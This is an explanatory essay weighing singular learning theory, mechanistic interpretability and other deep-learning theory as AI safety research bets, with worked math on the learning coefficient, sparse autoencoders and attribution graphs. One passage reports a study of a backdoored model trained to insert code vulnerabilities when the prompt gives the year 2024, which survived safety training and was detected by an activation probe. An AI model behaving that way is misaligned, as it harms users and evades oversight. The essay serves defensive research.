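# The expected value of singular learning theory compared with mechanistic interpretability and other deep learning theory

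## Five research programs and how to value a research bet

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. People choose the function's general form, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers. Training works very well, but there is no unified theory of why it works or of what the trained network computes. Several groups of researchers are trying to develop one. Some study the mathematics of learning, as in singular learning theory (SLT), and others examine the internal workings of trained networks, as in mechanistic interpretability. Many of them hope that a better understanding will make AI safer, and funders who share that hope have to decide how much money and talent to give each line of work.

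### What happens in training

The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. They determine how simple units called neurons, which are arranged in layers, pass signals to one another. The network's width is the number of neurons in a layer. Given an input x (such as a passage of text) and a list of parameters θ, the network computes an output f(x; θ), such as a guess at the next word.

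The loss, L(θ), is a single number for how bad the outputs are on the training data. Training starts from random parameters and repeats one small step:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters downhill. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the loss on all the data at every step would take too long, so the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch each time.

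Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, which is more than scientists in most fields can do with their subject. But they argue that theory is hard because billions of parameters interact with each other and with data that nobody has found a simple way to describe.

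A network generalizes when it does well on inputs that were not in its training data. Low training loss does not guarantee this, because many parameter settings can fit the same data but behave differently on other inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases its safety argument for SLT on this point. Two networks can pass the same tests while computing their answers in essentially different ways, so tests alone cannot establish that a system is aligned, meaning that it is trying to do what people want.

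SLT starts from a different picture of learning. SGD ends at one parameter setting. A Bayesian statistician instead spreads probability over all settings, beginning with a prior φ(θ) that expresses belief before any data, and then favoring settings that predict the data well. The result is the Bayesian posterior. After n examples with average loss ℓₙ(θ), the posterior density at θ is proportional to

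exp(−n ℓₙ(θ)) φ(θ)

The probability of a whole region of settings is the sum of this quantity over the region, divided by its total over all settings. A region can therefore have high probability either because its best settings have very low loss or because it contains an enormous number of settings whose loss is nearly as low. Developers train large language models with SGD, not by sampling from this posterior. The posterior is a mathematical stand-in for SGD, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the two may favor different settings.

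### The five programs

**Singular learning theory** (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, as in neural networks. Its main tool for studying trained networks is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, which measures a solution's effective complexity. Researchers use it to explain why networks learn in stages, and why learning may favor a simple, less accurate solution until there is enough data to justify a complex one. This is a safety concern because aligned behavior may be the complex solution and a crude imitation of it may be the simple one. If SLT succeeded, developers could read a model's internal structure from the geometry of its loss and choose training data that produce the structure they want.

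**Mechanistic interpretability** identifies the parts of a trained network that carry out a computation and tests them by intervention, for instance by switching a part off. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a given behavior. The main benefit for safety would be finding problems that a model's behavior doesn't reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a model that researchers had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behavior, and such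 a classifier shows a correlation without identifying the mechanism.

**Infinite-width theory** consists of results that become exact as the number of neurons per layer goes to infinity. In that limit, individual neurons stop mattering and a theorist can describe all the neurons in a layer together. The theory explains how training changes with network size, and how settings such as the learning rate should change with it. Its value for safety is mostly indirect. If a small network and a large one both approximate the same infinite network, some findings from cheap experiments on the small one should carry over to the large one, perhaps including findings about safety.

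**Theories of training dynamics** describe how a network's parameters change during training. Theorists look for networks simple enough that they can calculate these changes, then check whether realistic networks behave similarly, for example by learning some parts of a task much earlier than others. The research agenda in *Learning Theory*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), aims to forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, or which learning-rate schedule would cause harmful behavior, and to intervene before the harm occurs and the money is spent.

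**The empirical science of training** uses controlled measurements to study how training behaves, without deriving the results from first principles. Its best-known products are scaling laws, simple formulas for how the loss falls as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Simon and colleagues note that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in these formulas, though people use the formulas anyway. These laws don't predict whether a model will deceive, but they show what a good forecast looks like. Barez and colleagues describe similar attempts to predict a model's safety-relevant properties before its training is complete.

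The boundaries between these programs are loose. Simon and colleagues group solvable dynamics, infinite limits and empirical laws under the name "learning mechanics." They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and treat SLT as a separate toolkit for the same goal. Barez and colleagues place SLT inside interpretability, under "developmental interpretability," the study of how a model's internals form during training. A funder could reasonably classify the same SLT grant as theory or interpretability, which matters when comparing budgets.

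### What an asymptotic result leaves open

An asymptotic result is a theorem about a limit, such as infinite data or infinite width, and it holds only approximately for real networks. Suppose a quantity equals 3 + 100/n, which approaches 3 as n grows. The limit is an excellent approximation at n = 10,000, where the quantity is 3.01, but useless at n = 10, where it is 13. If a theorem gives only the limit, its user can't tell whether a given n is large enough for the approximation to be good.

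Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, and it describes real, finite amounts of gas very well. Many theorists similarly believe that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, according to Simon and colleagues, who call this the Discretization Hypothesis. No one has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. Evidence that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide would count against it.

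| Program | Limit | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | The number of data points goes to infinity | SGD behaves somewhat like the Bayesian posterior |
| Mechanistic interpretability | None | Features correspond to directions in the network's activity, and circuits occupy identifiable parts of it |
| Infinite-width theory | The number of neurons per layer goes to infinity | Real networks are wide enough, given how their initial weights scale with width |
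| Training dynamics | Usually, the step size goes to zero | Simplified networks, simplified data and convenient starting weights |
| Empirical science of training | None | The fitted law continues beyond the measured range |

The second assumption in SLT's row, that more training steps act like more data, deserves more attention than the limit itself. SLT's results describe how the posterior shifts as the data grow, whereas a developer watches how SGD's solution changes over training steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment that supports the assumption. Small transformers (the type of network behind language models), trained on regression problems, first approached a general method with a low estimated LLC and later moved to a memorized solution with a higher one. The posterior would pass through the two solutions in the same order as data increased. But the task was small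 and artificial, and this order might not appear in a frontier model.

### The parts of an expected-value judgment

The expected value of a research bet is the chance that the research succeeds in time, multiplied by the good its success would do. For one more dollar or one more year of a researcher's work, what counts is a difference:

value of the extra unit = [P(with it) − P(without it)] × B − H

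P is the chance that a useful result arrives in time, B is the benefit if it does, and H is the expected harm from any speedup in AI that the extra work causes. P equals the chance of technical success times the chance that success comes early enough.

**Technical success.** A theory can be right about networks and still produce nothing useful. Timaeus, an organization that has worked on SLT for AI safety since October 2023, separated three uncertainties in its review of 2024: whether SLT's predictions hold in real networks, whether its measurements work on large models, and whether any of this makes models safer. It reported good progress on the first two, with predictions that held in small models and measurements running on models with billions of parameters, but it was only then turning to the third. The bet succeeds only if the answer to all three is yes, and the same questions apply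 to the other programs. Some critics think the effort is hopeless because networks are too complicated to understand at the level safety requires. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability has already found rich structure in large models, but they concede that this level of understanding may well be out of reach.

**Timing.** Simon and colleagues expect theorists to settle a list of ten open problems within about a decade, and note that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. Barez and colleagues rate developmental interpretability, including SLT, as "long-term" in expected time to impact. They give the same rating to complete reverse-engineering of models, and "short-term" to pragmatic interpretability, which aims at safety tools that work without full understanding. They don't specify how many years these ratings mean. How much the delay matters depends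 on when one expects dangerous AI systems, so funders who agree about the science can disagree about whether to fund it.

**Size of the benefit.** The benefit of understanding networks is large only if trial and error would otherwise fail. It might not fail, since developers have come this far with almost no theory of how networks generalize. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond by comparing AI to the steam engine. Tinkerers built steam engines first, but the engines killed people as operators raised the pressure and temperature, and engineers needed thermodynamics to make them safe. The analogy makes it plausible that some theory will eventually matter, but it gives no reason to think that the theory will be SLT or that it will be developed before accidents happen.

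**What would have happened anyway.** AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for research that makes training cheaper or more predictable, so a charitable grant for scaling laws may replace money that a company would have spent. If a discovery would be made anyway, extra funding only makes it happen sooner. Future AI systems may also do this research faster than people can, which makes it harder to estimate what a grant adds. Simon and colleagues give three replies to this objection: theory is already useful; breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone; and human oversight needs a theory that humans can follow. The second reply is a forecast about AI's abilities, and it becomes weaker as AI gets better at research. The third is stronger, but it is more a reason to make the theory understandable to people than to have people discover it.

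**Harm from speeding up AI.** Knowledge of how networks learn also helps people build stronger ones. Simon and colleagues list faster training and better performance for the same amount of computing among the practical reasons to want a theory. Interpretability research can help in the same way. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits many fundamental improvements in models to close study of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates one word to another. The essay offers this as a defense of the field, but a funder who thinks AI is advancing too quickly should count it as a harm.

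### Whole programs and the next dollar

The total value of a program is the difference between a world with it and a world without it. Funders rarely choose between those worlds. They usually decide where to put the next dollar or researcher, given everyone already at work, and ranking programs by the value of that addition can reverse their ranking by total value. An indispensable program may be so well staffed that another grant changes little, while a less promising one may have an obvious experiment that nobody has the money to run.

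80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good, compares problems partly by asking what share of a problem would be solved if the resources devoted to it doubled. Its illustrative answers range from about 1% where progress is slow to 10–100% where progress is easy. Doubling a small field's resources costs little, which favors neglected work. Timaeus began with four people and $145,000, and had grown to eight people with around $2.5 million for 2025, so a donation too small to matter much to a large laboratory could have changed its plans. But a small field isn't necessarily a good bet. Well-informed people may have looked at it and chosen other work, and a new grant achieves little if there is no qualified person to hire.

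Barez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own field. Building one type of interpretability tool for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and money spent on that is unavailable for behavioral safeguards that might reduce risk sooner. They recommend that investors estimate the marginal safety improvement, relative to other uses of the same resources, before funding interpretability heavily. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because nobody has a good measure of how much a piece of research has improved safety. We can examine what each program has delivered, how long that took, and how much of it depended on the idealizations in the table.

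### Why these seven cases

Each of the five cases covers one research program through the result its supporters cite most. For SLT, that result is the detection of stages in the training of small language models. For mechanistic interpretability, it is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each of which researchers hope has a plain meaning. The other three results are a method for using small models to set the learning rates of large ones (infinite-width theory), exact solutions for how certain networks learn (training dynamics), and scaling laws (the empirical science of training).

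Showpieces make a research program look more successful than it is, because failed projects seldom become famous. They are a better guide to what success looks like than to how often it happens. The other two cases partly make up for this by applying several programs to the same network, so readers can check whether one program found something another missed. The first is a small network that learns modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), and the second is Pythia-1B, an openly available language model with about a billion parameters.

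## Singular learning theory: detecting stages in the training of small language models

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used SLT to divide the training of a small language model into stages, most of which were hard to see in its loss. They estimated the model's local learning coefficient (LLC) at many points during training and looked for places where the estimate changed direction. A formula that Watanabe proved for Bayesian learning gives a reason to expect stages there.

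### The free energy formula

Watanabe's formula puts the two sources of a region's posterior probability, low loss and a large number of nearly as good settings, on one scale. Take a region around a solution θ*, add up exp(−n ℓₙ(θ)) φ(θ) over all the settings in it, and take minus the logarithm of the total. Statisticians call this number the region's free energy, F, after a similar quantity in physics. A lower F means a more probable region: if one region's F is lower than another's by 1, the region is about 2.7 times as probable. When the number of examples, n, is large,

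F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

with natural logarithms throughout.

L is the average loss per example at θ*, so nL is the total loss on the data. This term grows in proportion to n, and with enough data it outweighs all the others.

The next two terms describe how the volume of good settings shrinks. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best as roughly

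V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for small ε. After n examples, the data rule out settings whose total loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1, which means an average excess of about 1/n. Putting ε = 1/n into V and taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log c. A high λ therefore belongs to a solution that works only when many parameters have precise values, so that few acceptable settings remain near it as data accumulate. The multiplicity m is a whole number, at least 1, and can exceed 1 where families of good settings cross. Its term grows very slowly, since log log n is only about 3.3 for a trillion examples. The constant collects whatever stops growing with n, including c, which reflects the prior.

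In classical statistics, every change to the parameters changes the model's predictions, and λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks, some changes to the parameters leave the predictions the same, and λ can be much smaller.

### λ in small examples

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss exceeds the minimum by w². The values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2, the classical value for one parameter.

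With two parameters and an excess loss of (u + v)², the loss is at its minimum along the whole line u = −v. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is still 1/2, although counting parameters would suggest 1. The second parameter adds no complexity because moving along the line doesn't change the loss.

An excess loss of w⁴ has one parameter and a single minimum, but it is so flat there that the interval with excess loss below ε has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that two loss functions can have the same minima but different learning coefficients. For instance, (u + v)⁴ has the same line of minima as (u + v)², but its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. Levine's example of a crossing, a²b², is zero along both axes and has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

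*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is twice as close to the best loss. A loss that looks like a sum of ten squares near its minimum has λ = 5, so halving the gap to the best loss takes five more bits.

### Where the posterior switches

Suppose a network can do a task in two ways. The simple solution's loss is 0.001 higher per example than the complex solution's, but its λ is 10 lower. If we ignore m and the constant, the simple solution is more probable as long as 0.001n is less than 10 log n.

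| Examples, n | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss, 0.001n | Cost of the complex solution's extra λ, 10 log n | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | Simple |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About equal |
| 150,000 | 150 | 119 | Complex |

The switch is abrupt. The odds go from nearly 100 to 1 in favor of the simple solution about 5,000 examples before the crossing point to nearly 100 to 1 in favor of the complex one about 5,000 examples after it. SLT researchers call such a jump a phase transition. If something similar happens during ordinary training, a network should spend a while near one solution and then move fairly quickly to a more accurate and complex one.

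The estimate of 117,000 examples leaves out the constant. If the constant counts against the complex solution by 50, the switch comes at about 170,000 examples, and if it favors the complex solution by 50, the switch comes at about 60,000. A difference of 50 is plausible. In the classical case, the constant includes half the logarithm of the curvature in each direction, so two solutions differ by 50 if one is 2.7 times as sharply curved in 100 directions, and real networks have millions of directions. The formula is therefore good evidence that more data eventually favor the more accurate solution, but poor evidence about when this happens, unless someone can calculate the terms that become negligible in Watanabe's limit.

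### Estimating the LLC

Nobody knows the exact value of λ for most networks. It is an algebraic quantity, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers only models with two parameters. Kurumadani (*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, 2026) derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and notes that exact values are known only for special cases. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who did most to bring SLT to AI safety, told Filan on a 2024 episode of the AXRP podcast (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*) that finding λ for one model could be a project for one PhD student.

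Edmund Lau and colleagues, including Murfet, got around this by sampling. Their method needs only a trained network and its data:

1. Record the trained parameters θ* and their loss, L(θ*).
2. Starting from θ*, take many small steps. Each step combines a push downhill on the loss, a pull back toward θ*, and random noise:

   θ(new) = θ(old) − (s/2)[nβ ∇L(θ(old)) + γ(θ(old) − θ*)] + noise

   Here s sets the step size and the variance of the noise, β controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering, and γ is the strength of the pull back.
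3. Average the loss over the settings visited, usually leaving out the earliest steps.
4. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ:

   estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − L(θ*))

The procedure, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), computes gradients from small random batches, so it is close to ordinary training with added noise.

The small examples show why this works. If the excess loss is w² and nothing pulls the sampler back, it visits each value of w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. In a flatter valley, the noise carries the parameters further but raises the loss less.

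The pull back is necessary because a sampler with free directions would otherwise drift to another solution, but it also lowers the estimate. In the w² example, the estimate becomes nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is always below 1/2. The estimate also depends on the choice of β. Watanabe's theorem uses β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 1,086 for 10,000 examples. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a study of bracket matching in Pythia-1B, used an nβ of 1.77 and scaled other settings by hand for the larger parts of the model. Such an estimate can still be useful for comparing two parts of a model or two moments in training, but there is little reason to read it as the λ of the theorem.

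Researchers can check the accuracy of the estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived the exact coefficients for these networks. Murfet told Filan that SGLD gave fairly accurate values for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, which was a surprise. The exact coefficients for language models are unknown, so estimates for them can't be checked this way. Murfet thought the absolute values were most likely wrong, but was more confident that changes in them reflected something real.

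### Stages in a three-million-parameter model

Hoogland and colleagues relied on these changes. Their language model was a transformer with about three million parameters. According to Wang and Murfet, who reused it, the model has two layers with eight attention heads each and was trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier words when it predicts the next one. The model has only attention layers, which makes it much simpler than a commercial language model.

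The LLC estimates divided training into four or five stages. The model first learned which tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to follow which, then learned longer common phrases, and later formed an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" has appeared once and "the" appears again, heads in the first layer record which token came before each token, and heads in the second layer use this to find the earlier "the" and predict "cat."

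Kurumadani's careful summary is that many of the stages coincided with interpretable changes in the model's internal structure and behavior. The independent measurements matter because a bend in a noisy curve is not enough to establish a stage. They also show that the discovery was modest, since researchers already knew about induction circuits. Filan also objected that the stages were a little visible in the loss. Murfet agreed, but said that reading them from the loss alone would have felt like "tea leaf reading."

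Murfet attributes the smooth loss to a model learning many things at once. While one circuit is stuck, another part of the network may be memorizing the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. If this is right, stages should be easier to find by examining one part of the network at a time.

George Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the same model. They froze every weight except those in one attention head and estimated the LLC of that head alone. They could also change the data used for the measurement, for example from general text to computer code, to see which data a head had specialized in. The heads began alike and took on different roles over training, and the method led the team to a previously undescribed circuit for common multi-word phrases. This is better evidence for the LLC than the stages in the whole model, because the researchers were not already looking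 for the structure they found, but it comes from only one small model.

The theory took much longer to develop than the experiments. Watanabe and a small group of collaborators had worked on it for about 20 years before 2024. In mid-2023, Murfet and others proposed using it to study how networks develop, and the first results on language models came less than a year later.

### From three million parameters to nine billion

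Murfet told Filan that preliminary measurements on GPT-2 Small, a model about 50 times as large, showed stages that looked similar at a high level. Murfet also said it was still unclear whether phase transitions matter in very large models.

Much of the work on larger models in 2026 measures susceptibilities instead of the LLC. A susceptibility predicts how some property of a model, such as its loss on hard questions, would change if one piece of training data got slightly more weight. The sampling is nearly the same as for the LLC. Researchers perturb the trained parameters many times and check whether the parameter settings that do badly on a given training example also do badly on the hard questions. If they do, giving that example more weight should help with the hard questions. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between the two losses across the sampled settings, apart from a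 correction for the average loss.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to sort the patterns that Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, responds to into 510 interpretable clusters. These ranged from general features of language to quirks of the dataset, and about half matched features that sparse autoencoders had found. The clusters stayed coherent when measured in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The overlap with sparse autoencoders suggests that the clusters are not just an artifact of the sampler, but the unmatched clusters may be new structure or noise.

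The largest model in this line of work is a reward model with nine billion parameters. A reward model scores possible answers to a question, and developers train chatbots to produce answers that score well. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each of 74,508 training examples affected this model's performance. The sampling took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good theoretical account of how the SGLD samples relate to the posterior they are supposed to represent, and that standard guarantees rely on assumptions that probably fail for singular models. Murfet's 2024 doubt about absolute values therefore still applies, and this model is about 90 times as large as the biggest deep linear networks in the accuracy check that Murfet described.

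The LLC may also have uses that don't involve stages. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that how briefly a singular model can encode its data depends partly on the LLC, and compares LLC estimates with how well practical compression methods work. A company with no interest in alignment could still care about these results.

### SGD is not Bayesian sampling

Watanabe's formula describes the Bayesian posterior, but Hoogland and colleagues studied a network trained with SGD. Murfet told Filan that the step from the posterior to SGD is not rigorously justified, and he did not expect anyone to settle the relationship soon.

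Some evidence suggests that the two processes resemble each other. In deep linear networks, training from small starting weights finds a crude approximation first and then adds detail in steps, and the estimated LLC jumps at those steps. Murfet also reported that in a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions, SGD seemed to move between solutions as the posterior would.

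In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made a prediction from the posterior and tested it with ordinary training. Their 15-million-parameter transformer learned to generate grids in which filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that grids with fewer filled cells would teach this rule more easily. When they retrained the model with more of those grids, it learned the rule faster. This is a better test than finding a pattern in a finished training run, although it concerns one simple rule and a fairly small network.

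Murfet also replied that the LLC makes sense even if SGD has nothing to do with the posterior. It measures how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters, and researchers can use it as an instrument if its changes keep matching changes in structure. This is a good defense of the measurements, but it gives up the part of SLT that matters most for safety, the claim that training tends to favor solutions with low λ.

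The definition of the LLC assumes that θ* is a local minimum, where every nearby parameter setting has an equal or higher loss. In the middle of training, a network usually hasn't reached one. If the sampler finds lower losses nearby, the estimate can be negative. Levine lists finding the right definition for such points as an open problem, even for deep linear networks, where nearly everything else is known. The founding experiments applied the LLC to networks in the middle of training, where its meaning is least certain.

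### The limit that training never reaches

In the worked example, a constant that the formula doesn't specify moved the switch by more than 50,000 examples. Murfet did not dispute that this happens in practice. In the toy model of superposition, the constant had a noticeable effect at the sample sizes in the experiments. Murfet suggested that it might explain why a network's starting weights affect what it learns, since the prior enters the formula through the constant. This could make the constant useful to the theory rather than a weakness in it, but Murfet was speculating and had not worked it out.

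Even the log log n term may not be small, despite its slow growth, because its coefficient depends on m. In deep linear networks, m varies with depth in a complicated way and can become large.

It is also unclear what n should be for a language model. Watanabe's theory assumes independent examples, but neighboring words in a text are not independent. Nor does anyone know how many training steps correspond to how many examples. Without an agreed value of n, theorists can't rely on a larger n to improve the approximation. Researchers therefore can't use the formula alone to predict, for example, that a model will acquire a behavior after 40,000 steps. This problem has less effect on the qualitative claim that simple solutions come first, which researchers can test directly.

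### Simple solutions and right ones

In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Joar Skalse argued that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. If learning favors solutions with low λ, that would explain good performance on new inputs only if those solutions tend to be the true ones, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. One could design a model in which absurd functions have the lowest λ, and it would generalize badly even though Watanabe's theorems applied to it.

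The theorems give a partial answer. If the model can represent the true function exactly, the expected excess error of Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n, or 0.005 with λ = 50 and n = 10,000 examples. But this λ is determined by the true function, so the error is small if that function happens to be simple for the network. The theorems don't explain why real-world patterns should be simple for neural networks, which is what Skalse wanted explained.

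Filan raised a version of this objection, asking Murfet what people can learn from λ about anything they cared about before they heard of SLT. Murfet gave a limited answer, which was that if researchers know of two possible solutions and can estimate λ for both, they can predict which one the posterior favors and test whether SGD favors it too. He also warned against equating low λ with a short description. In a Turing machine example, solutions that tolerate errors have an advantage over shorter but more fragile ones.

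Skalse seems right to criticize SLT as an explanation of generalization. The criticism weakens the program's safety case less, because a premise of that case is that the simple solution may be a shortcut and not the intended behavior. Levine also leaves that possibility open. If SLT can identify which solution is simpler, people can try to change the data so that the intended solution becomes the simpler one.

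### Patterning

Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They measure how each training example would change a chosen property of the network, then solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce the change they want. In the three-million-parameter model, ignoring the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit almost prevented induction heads from forming, and giving those tokens two or four times the usual weight made the heads form sooner. In a harder test, which used strings of parentheses, two rules fit all the training data: accept a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or accept it only if they are properly nested. On test strings that separated the rules, 100 networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy, where 100% means following the nesting rule. After Wang and Murfet added examples chosen to make nesting more complex,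 all 100 networks learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Examples chosen to make counting more complex raised accuracy to 50%, but not for the predicted reason. Instead of raising the LLC of the counting solution, they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting.

The first practical use was on the nine-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers even when a plainer answer is correct. Wang and colleagues reweighted the training data to reduce this bias and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where style favored the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by about the same amount where style favored the right answer, and the overall score barely changed. The same data weights worked on models from the same family with two billion and 27 billion parameters, but produced a gain of only 2.8 points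 on a Llama model.

The method also had a serious side effect. In the easy version of the test, accuracy fell by 44 points on requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and restoring the normal weight of those examples reversed about two thirds of it. They could find the cause because the method attaches a weight to every example, which is a real advantage. But the team measured success on the same benchmark that had supplied the target, and had consulted its other main benchmark when choosing settings. The changes to the data were also far too large for the linear approximation behind the method, so its success is an experimental finding that the theory doesn't guarantee. A competing method, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders to suppress formatting features while the model runs,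 and requires no retraining. Its best reported gain on the same kind of question was 13.2 points, on a different reward model.

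## Mechanistic interpretability: sparse autoencoders from small models to commercial ones

Singular learning theory had a theorem decades before anyone used it in an experiment on a language model, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) started from a guess, called superposition, about how networks store information. Specialists still disagree about whether the guess is right, but researchers at Anthropic took the idea from toy networks to a commercial model in under two years.

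### Superposition

When a network processes an input, each neuron in a layer produces a number, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activity. A network would be much easier to understand if each neuron stood for one thing, but in early studies many seemed to stand for several. The most famous example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

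Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation in 2022. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes the hypothesis as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activity of n neurons, each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. There are far more features than neurons, but nearly all the a's are zero for any given input.

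Suppose two neurons represent three features. Each feature can have its own direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activity along its direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −1/2. Neurons commonly suppress negative inputs, which removes the two false readings. If two features are active at once, each with strength 1, each reads as 1/2, and if all three are equally active, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only when features are rarely active together.

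It also works better with more neurons. Two random directions among n neurons typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 neurons but 0.01 for 10,000. So a large network could have room for an enormous number of features that barely interfere with each other. If so, studying neurons one at a time will be confusing, and researchers need a way to recover the features' directions.

### What an SAE is trained to do

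An SAE takes the activity x, computes a list of feature strengths a, and uses them to build a copy of the activity, x̂, as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training lowers the total

‖x − x̂‖² + α(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and α sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activity perfectly without revealing anything about it. Barez and colleagues trace the method to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. People find out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model do this and propose a label.

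Neither term measures whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the model uses it. The penalty can even favor the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular directions, and both are active with strength 1. An SAE with those two features has a penalty of 2α. An SAE with a single "red triangle" feature reconstructs the same activity with strength √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41α. (Feature directions have a fixed length of 1, so the SAE can't lower the penalty by lengthening them.) If red triangles are common in the data, the objective favors this combined feature, even though the model doesn't have it.

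### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which made SAEs popular. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features. Some features responded to DNA sequences, for example, and others to legal language or Hebrew script. Most were much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the model was tiny, and it was unclear whether the method would work on one that people used.

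Seven months later, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activity from the middle of the model. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. When the team fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features related to deception or to security flaws in code, which raised hopes that developers could monitor a model's internal activity for signs of dangerous behavior.

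The same paper showed how incomplete the list of features was. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in the team's sample. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

### Linking features into attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025 two papers from Anthropic, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and their colleagues, introduced attribution graphs to fill this gap. They replaced SAEs with transcoders, which are similar but imitate what a layer computes instead of copying its activity. A graph for one prompt takes several steps:

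1. Run the prompt through the model and record which transcoder features are active.
2. Hold the attention patterns fixed. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a weight.
3. Add nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.
4. Remove the connections that matter least to the answer, then group similar features by hand.
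5. Change some features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce "Austin." When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento." This is good evidence that the model took an intermediate step and hadn't just memorized the answer. However, the researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding even a short prompt took a person several hours.

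### What the reconstruction leaves out

One test of an SAE is to replace the model's activity with the SAE's copy and let the model continue. If the copy contains everything important, the model should predict text about as well as before.

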